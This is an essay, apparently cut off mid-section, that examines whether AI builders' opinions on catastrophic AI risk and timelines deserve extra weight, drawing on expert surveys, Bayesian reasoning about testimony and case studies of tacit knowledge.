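# Do the people who build AI systems know where AI is heading?

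## What does it mean to give builders special weight?

Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. People disagree widely about how large the risk is and when transformative AI will arrive. In these debates, people often argue that builders' opinions should count for more than other people's. A builder here is someone whose main work is designing, training, debugging or deploying machine learning systems.

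Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose company iRobot made the Roomba robot vacuum, gave builders special weight in 2017. Elon Musk had just called AI the biggest risk that civilization faces. According to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*, Brooks told an audience at MIT that the people who give such warnings "share a common thread: they don't work in artificial intelligence themselves". Builders, he said, know "how hard it is to get anything to work at product level". The think tank ITIF (2018) used the same argument against Musk, saying that he is an engineer and that the computer scientists who actually build AI see things differently.

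Brooks's claim that the people who warn about AI don't work in it was already too strong in 2017. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* had collected counterexamples, such as David McAllester, a machine learning professor whose work influenced the chess computer Deep Blue and who thinks it inevitable that machines will design better versions of themselves. The claim looks even odder after September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years working at OpenAI and Anthropic, told CNN's Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Critics of such warnings now complain that they come from inside the industry. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the AI industry for the story of doom, and Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, focuses on the heads of the companies. Other veterans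 still offer reassurance, as Jerry Kaplan does in an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. If working in AI is a reason to give someone's views extra weight, it applies to Coxon as well as Kaplan.

The remaining part of the remark is the claim that builders know something relevant to the question. An exchange from the year before shows how easily that claim goes wrong.

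### Etzioni's poll

In March 2016 the AAAI, the field's learned society, sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows on behalf of Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI. Fellows are people who have made sustained contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. The survey had a single question. It gave the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists the 80 replies, a response rate of 41%:

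| When superintelligence will arrive | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Within a decade | 0% |
| Between 10 and 25 years from now | 7.5% |
| More than 25 years from now | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni classed anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, a category that included 92.5% of the replies. He concluded in *MIT Technology Review* that few of the people who should really know believe AI is a threat to humanity.

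The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni's survey had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. Experts can expect it to be decades away and still think the risk is high, just as most people who worry about climate change expect the worst of it decades from now. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, which put him among the experts who supposedly saw no danger. The same results would have supported the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

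Bostrom had asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers how human-level machine intelligence would turn out. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that it would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This is better evidence on risk than Etzioni's poll, but "on balance bad" includes many outcomes short of catastrophe, so the 15% isn't an estimate of extinction risk.

In response, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and maintained that claims about AI risk need data, but did not defend the step from "far off" to "safe". Etzioni seems not to have believed in that step, since Inverse reported Etzioni's view that malevolent AI is reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years and more. The two sides were therefore much closer on whether the risk is real than the headlines suggested. They differed about urgency.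 A question about dates can help with that disagreement, but it can't also show that AI is safe, as Etzioni wanted it to.

### Which builders, and which question

AAAI fellows are mostly one kind of builder, academics who invent methods and publish them. Industry engineers get models to work inside products, and learn a lot about how things break when customers use them. Researchers at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, work with systems that outsiders haven't seen yet. Safety researchers study how models fail and how people might keep control of them; some train models all day, while others hardly write code. Brooks, a roboticist, knows how badly software handles physical objects. Calling all these people "experts" hides the differences in what they know. Of the 227 people who stated their type of employer in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial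 Intelligence* (2026), a panel study of AI risk experts, 102 worked at universities and nine at frontier AI companies. The organizers selected people for their work on AI risk, whereas Etzioni's list selected for distinction in AI, so there is no reason to expect the two groups to agree.

The questions differ too. People run together at least four of them:

- What can current systems do, and where do they fail?
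- What will systems do next year?
- When will transformative AI arrive?
- Will it end badly?

Builders get daily feedback on their understanding of current systems, because they can see whether their code runs. Feedback on predictions about next year comes more slowly, and nobody has had any on predictions about transformative AI or its consequences, since it hasn't happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that a forecaster can do well on a precise question, such as whether a system will pass 90% on a given test by a given year, and badly on a vague one about human-level intelligence. The same study finds no empirical basis for weighting AI researchers' knowledge of the domain against practiced forecasters' knowledge of forecasting.

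Brooks's own case for calm moves from what a current machine can do to where AI is heading. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he explains the limits of a Roomba. It circles over a dirty patch until the patch is clean, but it treats a person like any other obstacle and has no idea that houses exist. Readers should believe him about this, because he is a builder describing a machine he knows. He then says that malevolent AI is not worth worrying about for the next few hundred years, and the Roomba's limits are rather weak evidence for that claim. Oddly, he also cites an analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about human-level AI, which found no difference between experts' predictions and everyone else's, and comments that "no one knows, they just guess". If so, working in AI had not made anyone's predictions more credible, including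 Brooks's, at least about dates.

Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, sorts Coxon's statements in the same way. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, thinks Coxon is well placed to report what people at OpenAI and Anthropic are thinking but also makes claims outside Coxon's expertise. A reader can accept this distinction without sharing Marcus's confidence about the outcome.

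### Doing the work and being able to discuss it

Does a person have to build AI to judge it? In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to contribute to a field's work, from interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the people who do. Harry Collins is the standard example of interactional expertise. According to a review in American Scientist, after years among physicists searching for gravitational waves, Collins could discuss the subject in a way that passes for expertise but could not run the experiments or work through the mathematics.

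Credentials are not a reliable guide to either kind of expertise. Collins and Evans discuss Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after Chernobyl fallout contaminated the hills there. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how sheep graze and how rainwater moves on the hills, and they had farmed beside the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant for decades. Collins and Evans count this knowledge as contributory expertise, in some respects greater than that of the government scientists, who were reluctant to listen to the farmers.

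This case supports builders in one way, by showing that hands-on experience can teach things no certificate or textbook covers, and that outsiders are worse off for ignoring it. But Collins and Evans ask which fields of experience are relevant at all before they ask who the expert is. An astrologer may be very skilled at drawing up charts, but that skill doesn't justify a say in a technical decision. Collins and Evans also treat scientists who speak outside their specialism as ordinary citizens. Scientists who are close to a dispute but not involved in it tend to be more certain than those who are involved, because they hear a simplified version.

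A machine learning researcher who has never studied the arguments about loss of control may be in this position. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that only 21% of the AI experts it surveyed knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would have the same reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown. People who don't know the term aren't necessarily wrong about the risk, but the finding suggests that many builders formed their opinions without examining the main argument for it.

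Some skeptics say that safety researchers who don't write code have no standing to judge. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records that argument and replies that a non-coder can easily understand the effects of AI going wrong, and that plenty of AI leaders are worried anyway. The second reply is weak because it accepts the credential test and only points out that many people who pass it are worried. A better reply is that people can have interactional expertise, meaning they follow the technical work closely enough to reason about it without doing it. They still depend on builders who are willing to talk, and will miss whatever the builders can't put into words.

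Nobody has contributory expertise in AI catastrophes themselves. Safety researchers probably come closest, and even they experiment on today's models.

### Putting a number on it

"Special weight" can mean something fairly exact. It is how far a builder's judgment should move your probability beyond what the arguments and the public evidence already justify. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, treats an expert's belief as one more piece of evidence and applies Bayes' rule to it. In odds form the rule is:

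*odds after hearing the builder = odds before × (chance the builder says this if a catastrophe is coming ÷ chance the builder says this if none is coming)*

The fraction in parentheses is the likelihood ratio. Suppose you have read the arguments and put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that builders say "no catastrophe" 80% of the time when none is coming and 60% of the time when one is. The ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75, so your new odds are 0.75 to 9, or 1 to 12, which is a probability of about 7.7%. Their reassurance lowers your estimate by a little over two percentage points.

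The table varies the 60% and holds everything else fixed. It also shows the effect of a warning, assuming for simplicity that a builder who doesn't reassure you warns you.

| Reassures if no catastrophe is coming | Reassures if one is coming | Your 10% after reassurance | Your 10% after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 60% | 7.7% | 18.2% |
| 80% | 20% | 2.7% | 30.8% |

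Skill is not itself a term in the calculation, so it matters only if it makes what builders say depend on the true answer. The builders in the top row could be the best engineers alive, and their opinion would still be no evidence on this question, because they would say the same thing either way. On near-term questions, skill very likely does make a difference. If an engineer says "this model will pass the test" 90% of the time when it will and 20% of the time when it won't, a listener who began at 50% should move to about 82%.

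The middle row also implies that when a group mostly reassures, a warning from one of its members carries more information than another reassurance. Brooks's argument doesn't account for this. Builders also have ordinary reasons to reassure people, whatever the truth is. Sameer Singh, a machine learning professor, told Burch (2017), in *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg's Artificial Intelligence Divide*, that many AI researchers are positive about AI because "otherwise we wouldn't be working in this area".

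The number of builders who agree can also mislead. Ten who reached their views independently, each with the ratio of 0.75, would lower the 10% to about 0.6%, but ten who all took their view from the same famous colleague would lower it only to 7.7%. Goldman calls someone a "non-discriminating reflector" if that person is as likely to echo another's opinion when it is false as when it is true, and shows that such an echo adds nothing. Etzioni's 80 fellows had read one another's papers for years, so their replies were surely worth a good deal less than 80 independent opinions, though more than one.

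Giving builders special weight still leaves the decision with the listener. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), which is about when people should defer to AI systems, argues that an authority's view should be added to the rest of one's evidence, not replace it. The same applies to human authorities, so a listener shouldn't simply adopt a builder's stated probability. In *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, the statisticians Lund and Iyer (2022) note that many forensic science texts explain how experts should state the strength of evidence, but few explain how the recipient should use that statement. If a builder says "1%", the listener has to consider how likely this builder was to say so if the predicted event is going to happen, and how likely if it isn't.

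Giving builders special weight also risks counting the same reason twice. Brooks's reason was that getting AI to work in a product is hard. Anyone can weigh that reason, and it can also support the opposite conclusion, since a technology that rarely works as intended on the first try is not obviously safe. A listener who has already lowered the probability because of the reason should not lower it again by the same amount because a builder gave it. Special weight should apply only to what Brooks knows but couldn't or didn't say.

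The hard part is estimating the 60%. In Goldman's example of eclipses, a layperson can see whether an astronomer's prediction comes true, and after enough eclipses can judge how far to trust astronomers. No one can do that with AI catastrophes, so the figure has to come from indirect evidence about what builders see, what they would notice if things were going wrong, and whether they would say so.

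## What do different kinds of practitioner believe about timelines and risk?

In surveys, most builders give catastrophe a small probability rather than reassuring people or warning them, the only two options in the calculation above. How a listener should respond to that probability depends on what the listener already believed. A builder who says "5%" should calm someone who believed 30% and worry someone who believed 0.1%.

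### What AI researchers say about extinction

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. The researchers emailed people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues, such as the conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and reached 18,459 working addresses. They offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and 2,778 people (15%) responded.

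These respondents are builders who publish research. The list probably wouldn't include an engineer who maintains a bank's fraud detector, or someone who trains models at a company that doesn't let its staff write papers.

Every respondent got a question about high-level machine intelligence, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better ...". They had to assume it will exist one day and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Most of them then answered one of three direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024 preprint) gives the exact wordings and mean answers.

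| What respondents put a probability on | Answers | Median | Mean | Share who said 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
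| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

People usually quote the median of 5%, but respondents disagreed a lot. One in ten put at least 25% on an extremely bad outcome, and answers like these pull the means well above the medians.

People gave higher probabilities when asked about extinction through loss of control of AI than when asked about extinction caused by AI advances. The median was twice as high and the mean three points higher. Yet extinction through loss of control can't be more probable, because it is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, but the researchers had assigned them at random, and the gap between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. Apparently people think extinction is more likely once a question describes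 how it could happen. Someone who had worked out a probability from experience wouldn't change it for that reason, so the 5% is better read as "unlikely, but I can't rule it out" than as a measurement.

Grace and colleagues cite a much more extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk were nearly six orders of magnitude lower after they saw example odds of rare events. AI researchers may be less suggestible, since they work with numbers all day. Grace and colleagues also point out that their own respondents gave higher probabilities if they had thought more about AI risk, although one might expect more practice with rare events to produce tiny ones.

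The 5% has also been oddly stable. AI Impacts got the same median for extremely bad outcomes in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. From 2022 to 2023, the mean for that question did fall from 14% to 9%, but answers to the direct questions about extinction hardly changed. Researchers also brought their expected date for high-level machine intelligence forward by 13 years. The data fit at least two explanations. Researchers' view of the risk may rest on general attitudes that a year of new evidence doesn't change, or the evidence may have made AI seem both closer and more manageable, with the two effects cancelling out.

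### The 3% who worry about it most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In the summer of 2024, the team at University College London emailed 99,516 researchers who had written recent AI preprints. The response rate was 7.6%, and the team analyzed 4,260 replies. They asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", rather than asking for probabilities, and sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories. Only about 3% of the answers named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

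The two results are compatible, because the 3% is a share of people and the 5% is a probability. If every AI researcher gave extinction a 5% chance and thought a flood of misinformation was certain, they could all name misinformation as their greatest worry, and none would name extinction.

AI Impacts' own respondents also ranked misinformation well above an AI catastrophe. Grace and colleagues asked them how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, and 86% said that false information, such as deepfakes, deserves substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh. The same respondents gave extinction a median probability of 5%.

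The 3% also depends on how the team drew its categories. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from "existential risk", which the full table puts at 3.4%. The four categories add up to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. That total is an upper bound, because one answer could fall into several categories and not everyone who worries about alignment has extinction in mind. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, also says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% is incomplete and that a larger group worried about control or alignment.

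Still, the 3% is evidence of how seriously researchers take the 5%. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives. Someone who took that figure literally, and worried in proportion, would have trouble finding anything about AI that worried them more, yet most researchers were more worried about something else. People tend to worry about harms they can already see, so this doesn't prove that respondents were insincere about the 5%, but it suggests that many of them give the number when asked and don't think about it much otherwise.

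O'Donovan and colleagues criticize the AI Impacts survey along these lines, arguing that it treats researchers as people with privileged access to the future and leaves no room for them to describe the risks in other terms. They also note that the organization behind it focuses on existential risk. The criticism is fair up to a point, because a researcher who has never thought about extinction will still enter a number. But asking for "one thing" also shapes the answers. It leaves out a person's second-greatest worry, and it can't show whether the other 97% think the chance of extinction is 20% or zero.

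### Dates

The dates researchers give depend on the question's wording even more than their probabilities do. Grace and colleagues report an overall forecast of a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. They asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half how likely it was to happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. They fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Respondents who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

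Another group of respondents was asked about occupations instead of tasks: when could machines do every human job better and more cheaply than people? Their forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116, almost 70 years later than the forecast for tasks. That is strange, since jobs consist of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task should beat them at every job. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap. Two other differences between the questions seem too small to explain it. The jobs group had first thought about particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, and only the tasks question told people to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science.

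The answers are also three years old, and such judgments go out of date quickly. Grace and colleagues give the example of competition-level mathematics, which the AI Index, a yearly report on progress in the field, still listed in April 2024 among the things that AI did worse than people. Three months later, DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

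Newer dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people about AI over several years. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers the April and May 2026 round, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor.

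The experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, but both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Panelists gave that a median probability of 80%. For even odds overall, the probability under that assumption must therefore be 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The experts' conditional forecasts reached 50% at 2050 and 75% at 2065, so their overall even-odds date is roughly 2057. This is an approximation, because it combines medians that may come from different people.

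People who lead work on AI safety expect AGI much sooner. In February 2026, the organizers of a summit on existential risk surveyed the people who were coming, and the 59 who agreed to make their answers public gave a median date of 2033.

| Who answered | When | What has to happen | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors, tasks question | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
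| AI authors, jobs question | October 2023 | Machines can do every job better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, and most of the panel agrees | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same as for LEAP experts | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Safety leaders | February 2026 | Machines can do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply | 2033 |

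The difference in definitions doesn't explain why the safety leaders' date is so early. Their definition includes physical jobs, which LEAP's leaves out, and several of them said the need for robots made their dates later.

### Does it matter where a builder works?

In AI Impacts' survey, industry staff were mostly no calmer about AI than academics, although Brooks argued that getting AI to work in products calms people by teaching them how hard it is. Grace and colleagues found that both groups gave a median of 5% for extinction, and the same medians for bad and extremely bad outcomes. Industry staff were slightly more hopeful, with a median of 12.75% for an extremely good outcome against 10% among academics.

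The London survey found a similar pattern. Karanam reports that the share naming existential risk was about the same in industry as in academia. O'Donovan and colleagues did find small differences of emphasis. People in firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, a view similar to Brooks's. They were also more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their main worry.

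Researchers divide more clearly by their beliefs about AGI. About half of the London respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was the greatest worry for 2% of those who agreed and 10% of those who disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, so respondents may have been judging quite different claims.

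LEAP allows a broader comparison because many of its experts don't build AI. When the panel began in 2025, its organizers saw no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy experts. If builders had learned something from their work that changes the forecast, we would expect their forecasts to differ from the economists'. But they may have shared it with the economists or published it, in which case the rest of the panel would know it too.

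Researchers' timelines vary more with where they studied than with where they work. In all three of AI Impacts' surveys, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than those with degrees from North America. In 2023 they expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was also higher, at 10% compared with 5% for Europeans and North Americans. Nobody has a good explanation for these differences based on what the two groups know about machine learning.

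None of this quite refutes Brooks, because the industry staff in these surveys write research papers, and he was talking about people who ship products.

### Safety researchers

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, separates safety researchers from other respondents. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and about 10% replied. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. The table shows the average ratings for five of the nine statements.

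| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

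The survey had 111 respondents, but two of these groups are tiny. The averages for safety researchers all work out as a whole number divided by seven (1.57, for example, is 11 ÷ 7), which fits a group of seven. The industry averages fit a group of 14.

With so few people, the gap between industry and academia means very little. If four of the 14 industry staff had each answered one step lower on whether the risks are overstated, the industry average would have matched the academics'. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is much harder to remove, since all seven safety researchers would have had to answer nearly two steps higher. However, most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the study. They had probably discussed these questions with one another, so their answers shouldn't count as seven independent opinions.

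The safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 are a larger group, and they also gave higher risk estimates than other researchers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. Individual answers ran from 5% to 95%. Part of the gap between these estimates and AI Impacts' 5% may come from what people count as disempowerment. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. AI Impacts' question counted disempowerment only if it was as severe as extinction.

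The organizers invited leaders and thinkers who already work on existential risk, some of whom don't do technical work, so these 59 people don't represent safety researchers in general, let alone builders. Even so, the best-supported difference between kinds of practitioner in these surveys is that safety specialists see more risk than other AI researchers. The difference is large and appears in both Field's ratings and the leaders' probabilities. How much more risk a typical safety researcher sees is uncertain, because no one has surveyed a proper sample of them.

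The two sides also disagree about whether existing methods can produce AGI, which builders might be expected to know. Field's safety researchers were more inclined than the others to think they can. Most people in AI doubted it at the time. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This disagreement explains part of the dispute about risk, because someone who thinks AGI needs an undiscovered method has a reason to worry less, whatever they think about controlling it.

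### Do the others just not know the arguments?

Field suggests that skeptics may be unfamiliar with research on AI safety. Few respondents knew instrumental convergence well (63% had at most heard of it), and 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Those who knew scalable oversight well were much less likely to agree that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI (15% against 41%).

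But knowing the terms explains only a little of the disagreement. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers (−0.23 squared). Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern in their larger sample. Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median 9% chance of extinction, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues warn that the cause could run either way, because people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject.

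Field ran a small experiment, which can get around this problem. Software randomly assigned each participant one of four texts to read. Three warned about advanced technology: an excerpt by Stuart Russell on why AI might pursue the wrong goals, an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was an ordinary news article about preventing misuse of AI. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading.

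Their opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and even the texts that differed most had similar effects. If ignorance of the arguments were the main reason for skepticism, reading one from Russell should have made some difference. This is weak evidence, though, because only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, and readers learn little about a field from a short passage.

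Some skeptics still take the subject seriously. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both. They seem to think that the public debate exaggerates a problem that is still worth some of their colleagues' time. Industry staff were the most likely to call the risks overstated and the least likely to say that safety work wastes time, although with 14 people that could easily be chance.

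### Who answers surveys

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, was invited to take AI Impacts' survey but didn't. Quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Mitchell suspects that such surveys attract people who have few emails to answer or are keen to be heard, and therefore more junior people. AI Impacts also didn't recruit from any AI ethics conferences, which Mitchell counts among the top venues.

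Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the people contacted overall, so Mitchell was right about who answers. Their lower response rate doesn't seem to have changed the result much. Of all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 59% of those with more than 1,000 citations and 56% of those with more than 10,000. The share was lower, at 48%, among people who had spent twenty years or more in their field.

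People who are keen to be heard may not have been especially drawn to the survey, because the invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress. A determined recipient could have guessed the subject from the emails' links to earlier surveys in the series. But only 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so campaigners can't have made up most of the sample. The complaint about ethics conferences is still valid, because researchers who publish only there had no chance to answer and might well have ranked the risks differently.

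These checks cover what AI Impacts could look up, such as citations and employers, but they can't show what the 85% who didn't answer believe. If every one of them gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, the true share giving at least 5% would be about 9% instead of 58%. That assumption is implausible, but it shows how much the 58% figure depends on nonrespondents holding similar views to the 15% who answered. The London survey, with a response rate half as high, has the same problem.

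These surveys offer limited evidence about what people who build AI in industry believe. People who work in industry were only 61% as common among AI Impacts' respondents as among those who didn't respond. Three-quarters of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents work at universities or research organizations. O'Donovan and colleagues expect researchers' voices to become harder to hear as companies take over more of the field and keep more of their work secret. Both surveys, like Field's, treat industry as a single category. A researcher who trains unreleased models at OpenAI is counted with one who improves lane detection for a carmaker, so the figures can't show whether the people with the most access to new systems see the risk differently.

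## What do builders know from practice that is not written down?

Builders' views on where AI is heading should get special weight only where they draw on what builders know but can't or don't write down, so the case for that weight depends on how much such knowledge builders have.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but can't say which features they went by. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define this tacit knowledge as knowledge that people haven't formulated explicitly, and perhaps can't. Builders could publish what they merely haven't written down, but outsiders have to take their word for anything they can't put into words.

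### Lasers and bombs

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how the skill of building a TEA laser reached seven British laboratories. The TEA laser, which a Canadian defense laboratory announced in 1970, was a powerful gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. A working one could make concrete smoke, so builders could tell whether they had succeeded. Plenty had been written about the laser, and several groups tried to build one from written sources alone, but Collins met nobody who had succeeded that way. The people who got a laser working had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had taken on someone from there. One group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work, and gave up without finding out why.

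In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes a detail that kept people who worked from the articles from building a working laser. Someone with only a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench and run a long lead from it to the top electrode. The lead had too much inductance, so it resisted the sudden rush of current the laser needed. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

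Practice also taught people which details they could ignore. One laboratory could not machine its electrodes to the precise curve it thought the laser required. Another British team built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American team built one using lengths of aluminum banister rail as electrodes.

This is good evidence that builders know things outsiders don't, but not that they can tell where their field is going. The laser's inventors had gone ahead even though people who presumably knew about lasers had said and written that the principle couldn't possibly work. Some of the missing knowledge was also secret rather than tacit. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what people publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

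In 1995 MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that people could uninvent nuclear weapons. The physics would stay in the textbooks, but the skill of designing a bomb would die with the designers if they trained no successors. Their main evidence is how hard it was to copy a bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb the United States was about to test. Soviet physicists needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to make the original. By the 1990s American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted to MacKenzie and Spinardi that the programs didn't remove the need for human judgment. Only a few dozen fully experienced designers were left in the country.

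The Soviet delay is weaker evidence than it looks, because the country also had to produce plutonium in an economy that the war had wrecked. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that someone willing to take shortcuts might build a crude bomb reasonably quickly.

Still, their account includes a good example of the mistake that Brooks attributes to outsiders. The physicist Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, thought designing the bomb would be so easy that Edward Teller shouldn't bother to join the laboratory at Los Alamos. The work took several thousand people, and much of it was engineering that the physicists had expected to be simpler. But Los Alamos tested a bomb about two years after it opened, so someone who knew the work was much harder than Wigner thought could still have been badly wrong about how long it would take.

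### What is tacit about training a model

Engineers train a language model by having it predict text and adjusting its parameters, which are billions of numbers, to reduce its error. They watch this error, called the loss, on a graph. The loss should fall steadily, but sometimes it spikes. A faulty chip, a strange batch of data or overly large adjustments can all cause a spike, and the graph alone often doesn't show which one caused it.

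Meta published the logbook its engineers kept while training OPT-175B, a large language model it released in 2022. When the loss, a measure of the model's error, rose out of control, they went back to an earlier saved copy of the model, made smaller adjustments to it at each step and resumed training. That procedure is now public, but the engineers still had to judge how far back to go, how much to change, and whether to step in at all or wait for the loss to come down by itself.

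Some training failures don't cause a spike in the loss. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide by engineers at Hugging Face, describes one that the team nearly missed while training SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model. They planned to train it on about 11 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After one trillion, the loss was falling and the benchmark scores were rising. But the team had saved intermediate copies of an older model, SmolLM2, which had done better at the same stage, even though SmolLM3 was nearly twice the size and had better data.

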